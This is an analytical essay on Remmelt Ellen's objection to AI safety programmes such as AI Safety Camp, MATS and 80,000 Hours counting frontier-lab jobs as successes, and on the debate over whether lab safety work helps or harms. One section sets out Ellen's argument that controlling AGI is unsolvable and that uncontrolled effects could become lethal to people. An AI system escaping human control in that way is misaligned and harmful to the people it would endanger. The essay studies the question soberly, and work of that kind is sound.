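# Remmelt Ellen's objection to counting frontier lab hires as AI safety successes

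## What AI safety training programmes count as success

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI systems. Several organisations recruit and train newcomers, which people in the field call field-building. They often support their case to donors with placement metrics, which are figures on where their alumni work. The employers include charities, universities, government institutes and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic).

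Remmelt Ellen objects to counting jobs at frontier labs as AI safety successes. He helps run one of these programmes, AI Safety Camp, where he is the contact for projects that aim to halt or slow AI development. He has told donors that alumni jobs at the labs are a reason not to fund the camp. His objection depends on the distinction between safety work, which is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, whoever the employer is, and capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. Frontier labs hire people for both, and a placement metric does not always record which kind of work a person was hired to do.

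### The camp, the fellowship and the careers service

AI Safety Camp is part-time, online and open to newcomers. Participants join a small team under a research lead, work on one project and write up what they find. By early 2026 the camp had run ten editions and was raising money for its twelfth. It tells donors that it reaches people outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that it has helped participants produce research, "get jobs" and start organisations. In the same appeal, it announces a plan to incubate projects for slowing AI development.

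MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, takes people who are further along. It describes its main programme as a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, in which each fellow works closely with one or more mentors. Many mentors are researchers at frontier labs. Fellows get a stipend, housing and a computing budget. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, the summer 2026 round had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers.

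80,000 Hours is a careers service, and most of the people it helps never enrol in a programme. It publishes research and a podcast, holds about 1,400 advising calls a year, and runs a job board that lists about 5,000 vacancies a year. In early 2025 it decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work).

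### Why a job stands in for impact

AI safety training programmes aim to make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can observe that probability, let alone how much one graduate lowers it. Participants' research, an intermediate step towards that goal, is also hard to evaluate. When AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to assess its impact, Arb declined to rate this research because it found the value of any single piece of safety research too difficult to establish.

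A job is easier to observe, because it appears on a public profile within months. It also gives some information about the person, since an employer with plenty of applicants has assessed them and decided to pay them. The salary keeps them in the field without further grants. Arb included this benefit in its calculations, reasoning that if industry or government pays a new researcher, the charity that funded the training gets the later research for "free". A lab hire looks especially good by this measure. Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a nonprofit grant-maker, spends about $80,000 to support a safety researcher for a year, while technical staff at private organisations earn $200,000 to $300,000 in base salary, and up to $1 million at OpenAI or Anthropic including equity.

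The placement metric inherently favours employers with money. This is a problem because not all well-paid AI jobs involve safety work.

### Counting new researchers at AI Safety Camp

Arb tried to look past job titles and measure counterfactual impact, by counting researchers who would never have joined the field without the programme. For the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online, it searched the publication records of 101 participants for people with no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that grew from it. It found 21. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have joined without the camp. That left 8 people (7.9%) who plausibly changed career towards AI safety after attending.

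Arb had no comparison group, so some of the 8 may have been on their way already. A survey gave weaker evidence in the same direction. Of 24 respondents, 4 called the camp pivotal in their move to alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), and 8 others said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer the survey, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

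The cost per researcher comes from dividing a camp's budget by the number of people it converts. Arb used two budgets for a camp of 100 people, $60,000 and $300,000, and both ends of its range:

| Budget for 100 participants | 10 new researchers | 5 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The headline figure of $12,000–30,000 is the middle pair. It is lower than the $53,000 a year that Arb calculated for grants to people retraining for safety research, though those grants often go to people at a later stage.

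Arb declares a conflict of interest beyond the commission, because both of its directors are camp alumni with friends in the community. The investigator worked independently, but Arb invited the organisers, including Ellen, to comment before publication. The results also include Arb, as an organisation with two camp alumni among its founders.

That entry comes from a list of alumni positions in the camp's own funding case, which Arb quotes. The list covers 24 organisations, most of them nonprofits, academic groups and start-ups. It also includes one job and two internships at DeepMind, one job at OpenAI and one contract at Anthropic. These few positions are listed alongside posts at safety charities, without any description of what the person did there. Arb likewise counts a Google software engineer's move to OpenAI's Superalignment team after the camp as a successful career in AI safety,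 though in that case the team at least indicates the role.

Arb did not assess whether the publications reduce the danger, which is the question that matters most to Ellen's objection. It remarked that it is often unclear "how much a particular work contributes to safety versus AI capabilities", and counted publications instead. The $12,000–30,000 figure is therefore the cost per person who has newly begun to publish on AI or AI safety.

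### What MATS alumni call their own work

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and asked them to classify themselves. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control", 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% chose the equivalent category for AI capabilities.

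That 1.4% was one person. MATS first published 7%, based on five alumni, then corrected it because two of the five had finished the programme too late to fall within the survey's scope and two others had replied in September 2024, after the cut-off for the statistics. Including those two late replies would make the share 3 in 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considered misleading because it would still leave out other alumni who replied late. The correction seems fair, but the figure is weak evidence, since two replies can roughly triple it and some 85 alumni didn't respond. People who had gone into capabilities work may also have been less eager to tell a safety programme about it.

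The written answers are more revealing than the percentages. All three in-scope alumni who chose the capabilities category also described their jobs. One wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model and gives it most of its general ability. Another was working at an incubator on start-ups meant to boost AI safety. The third wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". A colleague with the same duties could have ticked only the alignment box and been counted in the 49%.

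A reader asked MATS what share of alumni had gone to the labs in any role. MATS replied that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen alignment and control in the survey, and that some had also chosen capabilities. It said it would research everyone's actual employer separately. The 49% therefore includes lab staff, but the survey does not show how many.

MATS's later figures cover far more people. In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them worked at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. By 2026 MATS had trained over 527 researchers and still gave the share as 80%, with Meta AI now among the employers it named. Its longitudinal career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every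 one in a capabilities role. An 80% retention rate is high for any training scheme, but the total of more than 200 doesn't show how many people went to labs rather than charities.

In its call for autumn 2026 applicants, MATS names alumni's employers instead of describing their jobs. It writes that alumni "join alignment organizations, including Anthropic and MIRI". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit. Anthropic has alignment researchers, but it also has the pretraining team that two survey respondents had joined.

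MATS has also used lab jobs as a yardstick in its internal reviews. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked mentors to assess their scholars, and they judged that 41% of the 56 they evaluated could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. A review of the spring 2024 extension phase was less specific about the role. Most scholars in that phase hoped to join a frontier lab, and MATS reported "no clear successes" among those who planned to.

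Some evidence suggests that MATS alumni who join labs mostly go into safety roles. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that frontier labs separate safety research from production implementation, which means building safety measures into a product without making it less useful. Labs fill implementation posts largely from their existing engineers, so an outsider from a fellowship is more likely to enter through research. The interviews collected impressions rather than counts of hires, and they provide little information about which roles people move into after joining.

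### Who gets the credit

Causation is an even clearer problem for 80,000 Hours, because it often only shows someone a vacancy. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 142 people landed opportunities in 2024 that they had found on its job board, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It believes the true number could be up to three times higher, since many people never report back. But some of the 142 would surely have seen the same advertisement elsewhere.

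80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. In the first part of 2025, it found 15 cases in which someone took a role that probably would have stayed empty otherwise. In each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would have missed that person, but weaker evidence that the role would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired its second choice.

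80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the end of 2025 attributes around 181 new placements to its job board, based on a survey of 91 organisations. Fellowships count as placements, and 80,000 Hours mentions MATS as one it is particularly excited about. Someone who joins MATS after finding it on the job board is therefore a success for 80,000 Hours, and becomes a success for MATS when an employer later hires them. Each organisation may have helped, but adding their totals would count that person twice.

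The job board also lists jobs chosen for career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person's later work more effective. Many MATS alumni describe the programme's benefits in similar terms. When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé and 24 with professional connections. According to the unsigned analysis of the survey, successful alumni were more likely to answer. A stronger résumé also helps an applicant to any team at a lab.

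Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both MATS and 80,000 Hours. In 2023 it asked 329 people what had shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of its capacity-building team, gives the results. The team chose people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, impactful work on global catastrophic risks, including employees of AI labs. Without prompting, 60% listed a team-funded programme or organisation among their top four influences. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% (66 people). Six people listed MATS, which was then still new.

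The essay acknowledges that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had its grants in mind. Even so, 20% is a lot for one careers service, and the survey makes it hard to argue that such programmes have no effect. But Coefficient Giving picked people whose work it already considered worthwhile. Its survey could not show how many others the same programmes had steered into capabilities work, or whether the lab employees in the sample were reducing the risk.

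### Employer, role, cause and effect

A placement figure can conflate four separate facts: the employer, the role, the part MATS played, and the effect on the world. One MATS alumnus, for example, wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". This identifies the employer but not how the role is divided between alignment and pretraining. It also doesn't show whether the fellowship brought this person to Anthropic, brought them there sooner, or steered someone who was already going there towards alignment. The effect on the world depends on how far the alignment work lowers the risk, how far the pretraining work raises it, and who would have held the post instead.

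A public profile shows where a programme's alumni work. Finding out what they do there takes a job description, preferably one that is kept up to date, because people change teams. To isolate the programme's effect on their careers, an evaluator would want to follow similar people who did not attend, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Arb had no such group, and the MATS surveys went only to alumni. Better tracking could improve all of this evidence. The effect on the world is harder to measure, because it depends on whether safety work inside a frontier lab makes the lab's products less dangerous or mainly helps the lab to build them, which alumni records cannot show.

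## Ellen's case against counting lab hires

Ellen made his remark about alumni in January 2025, while the organisers were raising money for the camp's 11th edition on Manifund, a website where donors can question the people they fund. He was replying, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, to Austin Chen, who had given $1,000 and listed several reasons for not giving much more. One was Ellen's support for projects to halt or slow AI, known as stop/pause work. Chen disliked the polarisation such work might cause, and was inclined to think that it might be good for AGI (artificial general intelligence) to arrive early.

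Ellen answered that the camp hosted about five times as many projects of other kinds. Some of those worried him too, because they assumed that large AI systems are easy to make safe. Alumni who promoted or sold solutions based on that assumption could end up supporting safety-washing, the use of safety work or language to make a company look more responsible than it is. He was unsure how far the camp had taught people to avoid making things worse. He added that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and said "that would be a reason not to donate to us". He said twice that these were his own views and that his co-organisers, Robert Kralisch and Linda Linsefors, would have theirs.

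Ellen did not say what these alumni did at the labs or how much harm he thought they had caused. Later in the reply he complained that some alignment researchers had helped OpenAI by confidently declaring that they could make AGI safe, and others by creating "shallow alignment techniques" that made its products easier to sell. He did not accuse any camp alumni of doing either.

The organisers had already taken a joint position in the appeal, writing below their list of alumni jobs that they consider positions at OpenAI "to be net negative" and are "seriously concerned" about those at other labs. Yet they also used alumni careers to attract donors, crediting the camp with 43 jobs in AI safety, a figure they did not explain. Their list contains 46 positions, excluding internships and scholarships and counting "2+ founders" as two. Without the three at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the total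 is 43. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that they left the lab jobs out of their figure. A donor who shares their concern can at least see those jobs on the list and discount them.

### Four reasons against safety jobs at the labs

Ellen had given his reasons a year earlier, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). He posted it under his first name, Remmelt, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He argues that a technical safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. His objection therefore extends beyond capabilities hires to people who work on safety. The post is a short list, and most of the reasoning is in Ellen's replies to readers.

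Ellen's first argument is that complexity is growing too fast, because engineers keep enlarging models and connecting them to more of the outside world. He thinks this multiplies the ways a model can go wrong faster than anyone can invent general methods to contain it. If he is right, safety methods should fall further behind with each generation of models. He supports this by comparing the labs with makers of medical devices, cars and even kitchen appliances, who design a product for particular uses and users, whereas the labs sell one model for every purpose. He accepts that safety research makes a big difference to small, specialised models. The comparison is a fair reason for pessimism about general-purpose models, but it does not show whether safety methods are falling further behind.

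Owen Cotton-Barratt, who pressed Ellen hardest in the comments, pointed out that complexity alone makes the jobs less attractive but doesn't make safety research harmful. Ellen agreed that it would only push the value of the research towards zero, not below it, leaving aside what the researcher might have done elsewhere.

Ellen next claims that safety findings feed products and new capabilities, which could make a safety hire harmful. Techniques for inspecting and aligning a model can help engineers turn it into something people will buy, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. For the hire to be harmful in this way, the boost to capabilities would have to outweigh the gain in safety, and the lab would have to be unlikely to get the same boost from someone else soon. A reader of the copy on LessWrong, another forum where people discuss AI safety,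 doubted the second condition because rival researchers are usually close to the same discovery. Ellen replied that, in his opinion, a specialist might well think of something others had missed.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides better evidence. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes how alignment researchers helped all three labs use it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Some alignment researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, which let a model search the web, hoping that looking things up would make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, researchers applied RLHF to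 a model called Sparrow, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Beth Barnes also cautioned that OpenAI had trained the small model in its comparison to match the raters' own preferences, so their ratings probably overstated how good it was. Ngo himself is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He concludes that the label "alignment research" has become too loose to show that a piece of work does good. His account makes a convincing case that safety work can contribute to products. It is weaker evidence about a typical recruit from a training programme, because it follows a few influential researchers and one exceptionally useful technique.

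Ellen also expects competition to change what safety staff do. He cites public events involving whole companies: DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could commercialise, OpenAI set up a company and worked with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. In September 2025 he wrote a much longer case against Anthropic's founding circle. Several of them, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Ellen argued that this work and their later competition at Anthropic did much to speed up AI development. He called the piece a "countercase" and said it was not balanced. He also told people who had joined Anthropic later that it was probably not about their work. Most of the recent graduates of training programmes would be in that group.

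His evidence about individual employees is much thinner. He argues that a manager can order a safety researcher to do other work, and that anyone who refuses may lose the job. His one example is a rumour that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours getting Gemini, Google's AI model, ready for launch. Ellen wrote that he could not confirm it. When a LessWrong reader asked for his source, he said he had heard it from someone who had heard it from a person connected to people at DeepMind. A rumour that indirect should carry no weight, and Ellen asked anyone with better contacts to check it.

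Ellen adds that working long hours for a company, alongside its other employees, is bad for a person's judgement about safety. He mentions a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the control problem and never got back to him, but this could have happened for many other reasons. To show harm, he would need evidence that labs often move safety staff to capabilities work, and that those staff then contribute more to it than the engineers who would otherwise have done it.

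The most important of Ellen's four premises is that a visible safety effort helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market its products. He distinguishes actual safety, which depends on what the technology does to people, from perceived safety, which is how safe outsiders believe it is. Labs need investors to cover their costs, customers to keep buying and regulators to leave them alone. Outsiders who believe a lab has the danger under control are less likely to demand restrictions, which Ellen thinks would do far more good than the lab's research.

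Cotton-Barratt's version of this argument, which Ellen called "a great summary", is that better work by a lab's safety team raises perceived safety much more than actual safety, so the work's overall effect is currently negative. The argument works only if outsiders notice the research and relax because of it, and if they would otherwise have imposed helpful limits.

Cotton-Barratt doubted that investors and regulators notice. He thought they could hardly tell whether a lab's safety team includes top researchers, so a weaker team would do little damage to the lab's image. Ellen called this "a fair argument" and said that he would think about it. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count each lab hire as a loss. If a lab's reputation depends on having a safety team at all, one more recruit from MATS barely changes it, while the recruit's research might still reduce the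 risk a little. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that staff who monitor models for dangerous abilities could make a lab look less safe by raising the alarm. Ellen expected the labs to market even those warnings as a sign of how powerful their models were.

Ellen allows exceptions. When Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety, Ellen said he would welcome employees who narrowed the uses for which a lab designs its models. He opposed "close-to-ceremonial" roles that cannot keep up with the scaling. He also called whistleblowing "the crux for me". If some employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers at the labs do more good than harm.

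Cal Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". This qualifies Ngo's statement that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. But the words Newport quotes are a warning, and Ellen wanted insiders to hand over evidence that could support lawsuits, such as proof of which copyrighted works a lab had trained on.

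### If advanced AI can be controlled after all

Ellen doubts both the pace of lab research and whether it can succeed at all. In his Manifund profile, he describes his technical research as clarifying why the problem of controlling AGI "would be unsolvable". He leads a project with the researcher Anders Sandberg to formalize this claim, and they have received $305,000 in grants for the work.

Ellen argues that a more capable system has more components, and that the number of ways those components can interact with each other and their surroundings grows even faster. Any control mechanism, including one inside the AI, has to detect, model, evaluate and correct the effects of those interactions, and he argues that it can only ever do this for some of them. He expects that the effects it misses will tend to persist if they help the system's components survive and multiply, as in evolution, and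 that these will eventually become lethal to people.

The weak step in the argument is from incomplete control to catastrophe. A control mechanism doesn't have to track every effect of a system, as long as it keeps the dangerous ones rare enough, and incomplete coverage doesn't show that the dangerous effects are among those it misses. Cotton-Barratt had a different objection. He doubted that control methods would work on arbitrarily powerful systems, but thought they might work long enough to get important help from AI with the next stage of the problem. Ellen replied that the limits he had in mind would also apply at every later stage.

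Much of his case holds without this belief. Safety techniques can still contribute to products, and competition can still change what a lab's staff work on. Both points may matter more to someone who thinks researchers could solve the control problem with enough time, because a faster race would leave them less of it. The premise about complexity becomes an empirical question about whether safety methods are keeping up. Safety-washing remains possible, but the research would also have some real safety value to weigh against the false reassurance. The balance could then differ from job to job, so Ellen's general verdict on lab safety jobs would no longer follow.

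Joe Rogero reached a similar verdict in 2025 without claiming that controlling AI is impossible, writing that when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier lab, the answer is always "No". In Rogero's view, no lab is on track to solve the hard problems before it builds superhuman AI, and until then, most of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling". Rogero credits the labs with some landmark alignment research, but calls their efforts too little, too late. This argument relies on a forecast about timing, so it is easier to accept than a proof of impossibility, but events could also more easily prove it wrong.

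Rogero recommends policy work, or research at organisations that are not trying to build AGI, such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Both already employ AI Safety Camp alumni. Someone who followed this advice could stop counting lab jobs as successes and still find plenty of others in the camp's record.

### Withdrawing endorsement together

Someone asked Ellen why it would be worse for a member of the effective altruism community to take a lab job than for an outsider. He answered on LessWrong that it was limiting to treat this only as an individual decision, and compared it to a protest, which works better when more people turn up. He had already complained to 80,000 Hours about the lab vacancies on its job board. He asked what would happen if it and similar organisations stopped recommending such jobs and said openly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety.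 He thought that a whole community would then see the need to restrict the labs, and he would accept less talented people filling the posts as a result.

This partly answers the objection that one recruit makes no difference to a lab's image. A single researcher's absence may go unnoticed, but politicians and potential recruits might notice if most of the AI safety field refused to endorse the labs. But a boycott large enough to damage a lab's reputation would also deprive it of many employees who worry about catastrophe.

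A joint withdrawal would also work only if the labs needed the field's approval. In an earlier Manifund discussion about suing AI companies, Ellen himself said that the labs had relied on the community's money, recruits and ideas much more as start-ups than they did by then. A withdrawal would probably have had more force in those early years.

Ellen did not discuss placement figures in this argument, but it applies naturally to them. When a training programme presents a job at OpenAI as an achievement, donors and applicants can reasonably infer that the field approves of OpenAI, whatever the person was hired to do and even if they have a negligible effect on the lab.

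Ngo makes the related recommendation that people in the field should assume they are choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others copy them and each decision helps set a norm. Someone who reasoned this way would be much less likely to join an organisation they considered unethical in order to limit the damage it does.

One researcher replied that this is hard to sustain. His group had discussed ways to make language models better at carrying out tasks in early 2023, but published nothing because the ideas would obviously have advanced capabilities. It got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Similarly, placement metrics can record a job at a lab, but they include someone who turns one down only after that person finds another job the programme counts.

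### Disagreement among organisers and donors

Linsefors, who was about to step down as an organiser, gave her own view in the discussion on the Manifund page. She supported all of the camp's stop/pause projects and had suggested listing them first on its website, because she did not think researchers were on course to solve alignment in time. Unlike Ellen, she thought it was worthwhile to work on technical alignment while also trying to slow AI down. But she agreed with him that much of the field is "way too friendly with the AI frontier labs".

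The camp lost support because of Ellen's direction. One former participant declined to back it because of his campaigning against AI art and for stopping AI, which they thought probably made the camp harmful overall. Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, found only a small fraction of the proposed projects exciting, and recommended against a grant. He later said that he considered calls to stop AI reasonable, and that he did not fund the camp himself mainly because he found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and overconfident. He had also heard several people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. On Manifund, Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that a camp open to many kinds of project will always include some that a given donor dislikes. A commenter on *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* also thought the obstacle was the organisers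 themselves, not their political views.

Other donors judged the camp separately from Ellen's theories. Lucius Bushnaq had debated the control argument with Ellen at length and found it unconvincing, but still gave $5,500. Bushnaq believes that without the sixth camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, if at all. The project he began there continued for two more years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research.

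None of these donors complained that alumni had joined the labs. Thomas Kwa came closest to the subject, in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' January 2024 appeal. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. Treating entry to a lab as a sign of ability, he argued, among other things, that the camp was unlikely to attract the best talent because MATS had become more prestigious and some people now went straight to residencies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

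## The case for sending people to the labs

80,000 Hours has argued with Ellen directly about lab jobs, and its advice has changed a lot since the argument began. In May 2023 Ellen emailed its staff to complain that its job board listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, with a tagline calling its jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. He suspected that more than half of the board's readers knew little about either company's record.

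Some of the vacancies had no obvious connection to safety. OpenAI wanted an IT engineer to support its Macs and local network. Anthropic wanted a product manager to prototype services for users, and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" to work out and document the best ways to use its model for customers' tasks. Ellen asked how staff weighed any safety benefit against sending skilled engineers to build the labs' technology. He hoped to settle the matter privately, but said he would go public if they did not address it.

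80,000 Hours took down one listing Ellen had flagged, for a full-stack software engineer on a "Human Data Team", because it looked more focused on capabilities than the version staff had first seen. Otherwise, staff referred him to their published advice. Ellen answered that people would look at the vacancies without reading the advice, and suggested putting a warning in the listings themselves. By his account, staff then stopped replying, except to say that they were considering more material on the trade-offs.

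### The public exchange of February 2024

Ellen published his email in February 2024, in the comments under his post against lab safety jobs. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied the same day. He disagreed that technical safety research at the labs is harmful overall, and said that for some readers a lab job could be the best career step, "even in non-safety roles", which was the core reason for listing such jobs. He had made the case at length in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* (June 2023), which also warned that some roles could do substantial harm.

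Ellen replied that the board undercut this warning. The article told people to take enormous care before joining a lab, while the board advertised lab jobs to them, and he asked how many applicants had read the article first. He also disputed Hilton's suggestion in the article that faster progress at the existing labs might keep less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. This is a good counterexample because Google responded to ChatGPT by competing harder.

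Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, followed up five days after Hilton. Staff had linked to the article from the labs' descriptions after it came out, but had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks before Ellen's post. Barnes restored them and thanked Ellen for pointing out the problem. Barnes also removed the prompt engineer and librarian job, which staff had decided was below the board's standard.

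Ellen had twice prompted 80,000 Hours to withdraw a job it had supposedly handpicked. Two listings are a small sample, but they suggest its checks on lab vacancies were loose. Neither removal addressed his larger claim that the safety jobs also do harm.

### The call to drop OpenAI

In July 2024 the forum user Raemon went further than Ellen's request for warnings, arguing in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) that OpenAI had lost any claim to the field's help. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, but had provided far less. It had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought that they would need unusual skill and a plan for handling its culture, and that a public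 job board was a poor way to find them.

Barnes agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively but denied that a listing endorses the employer. The board is meant to show people roles where they can work on an important problem or build career capital, and a bad company can still offer such roles. After the previous month's news, Barnes had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The case for the security jobs is fairly strong, because even if OpenAI is reckless, the world is probably safer if nobody can steal its models. Raemon disagreed with this only weakly.

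The safety jobs were harder to judge from outside. Raemon examined an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher and thought it 60% likely to be a capabilities job with token language about alignment. Barnes relied more on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, but said that evidence such as a year without relevant safety research would count against listing a team's jobs. A test that outsiders can check is useful, but the research behind RLHF, which helped produce ChatGPT, would have passed this one easily.

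Several commenters doubted that readers would separate the role from the company. Cotton-Barratt proposed one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for everything else. Habryka wanted blunter warnings, and compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does. Barnes rewrote the note on OpenAI's listings twice. Linsefors had looked for the July version and could not find it. By August, 80,000 Hours had changed "recommended" to "posted" when describing specific OpenAI jobs, and it pointed readers to "concerns about doing harm" at all three labs.

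A commenter named Elizabeth asked who would benefit from the listings, since anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI must already know the company exists. Jeff Kaufman, who had been defending the board's approach, agreed that the listings might not improve anyone's plans. If so, they would not add many people to capabilities work either. Their main effect would be on OpenAI's reputation, the effect that worries Ellen most.

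Ellen commented under Raemon's post to correct the history. Barnes had described the jobs that the board used to list as "more tangentially safety-related", but only five months earlier Hilton had defended lab jobs with no safety role. Ellen was right about that, but less accurate in blaming OpenAI for "firing" the whole Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved after senior members resigned. He also pointed out that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

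### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) posted a substantial revision of Hilton's article in August 2024, saying that events since the first version had made them more concerned about the labs. The revised article, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, was still 80,000 Hours' main advice on the subject in September 2026. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". Its summary describes "some" lab roles as having high potential to reduce risk, where the 2023 summary said "many".

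80,000 Hours now thinks the overwhelming majority of lab jobs speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the lab's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the lab succeed. These jobs include engineering roles that make models more powerful and roles in product, marketing, sales and operations, so the advice would probably rule out most of the jobs in Ellen's first email. The exceptions are technical safety research, information security, some governance work, and designing a lab's rules for releasing models safely. 80,000 Hours believes people in these roles can reduce the danger even at a company that is increasing it overall.

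The job board moved in the same direction. In 2025 Barnes said its policy was "to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", and invited readers to report any listings that were safety jobs in name only. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains the next big change, when the board dropped mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change to concentrate on AI. The board announced no new rule for the labs. Safety jobs at OpenAI also remain acceptable elsewhere in the effective altruism community. In June 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a $325,000 job at OpenAI modelling and forecasting catastrophic risks.

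80,000 Hours has accepted much of Ellen's complaint about capabilities and product jobs, as well as his demand for warnings beside the listings. It has rejected his central claim, that safety researchers at the labs do more harm than good, and has not boycotted any of the three labs. In these exchanges, its staff did not answer his question about how many applicants read the warnings. Ellen can take credit for two deleted listings and the restored links. The larger changes followed the events at OpenAI, and Barnes attributed the rewritten notes to internal discussions and the July commenters.

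80,000 Hours also has an indirect connection to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason to check 80,000 Hours' judgement of those companies against other sources, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments for lab jobs are sound.

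### If someone else would take the job

A common defence of lab jobs is that labs will fill their vacancies anyway, so it is better if they hire people who worry about catastrophe. The commenter JackM made this argument to Raemon, adding that there are too many talented researchers for a boycott to slow a lab down much.

Suppose the person Anthropic hired as a prompt engineer and librarian was 5% better at the job than the runner-up (an invented figure, but the reasoning works with any other). By this argument, the new employee would be responsible only for making Anthropic's documentation slightly better than it would otherwise have been. Any harm from making Anthropic's product more useful would be small, and so would any good. A bigger gap between the two candidates would increase both. A training programme cannot excuse the harm on the grounds that someone else would have taken the job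 and also claim full credit for the good.

The two candidates might also differ in how much they care about safety, which is what JackM had in mind. But this difference matters only if the job lets them act on it. Someone who tests whether a model is safe to release has many more chances to do so than someone who documents prompts for customers. The argument works best for the few jobs in which an employee's judgement affects how much risk the lab takes.

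80,000 Hours considers the replacement argument a weak excuse for harmful work. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done. Barnes also said that the board would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage than someone else, calling this "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". Ellen and 80,000 Hours mostly agree on this point but disagree about which jobs are harmful.

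### Influence and warnings from inside

Shiller suggested to Ellen that capabilities researchers would take safety more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone worried about it. Cotton-Barratt similarly expected a lab with concerned staff to react more seriously when a system showed troubling signs. But Ellen thought competition would push labs to use whatever they learned for profit and power. He accepted that it would count against his conclusion if safety researchers persuaded their colleagues to stop scaling up dangerous systems. He hadn't seen this happen, but said he hoped to change his mind.

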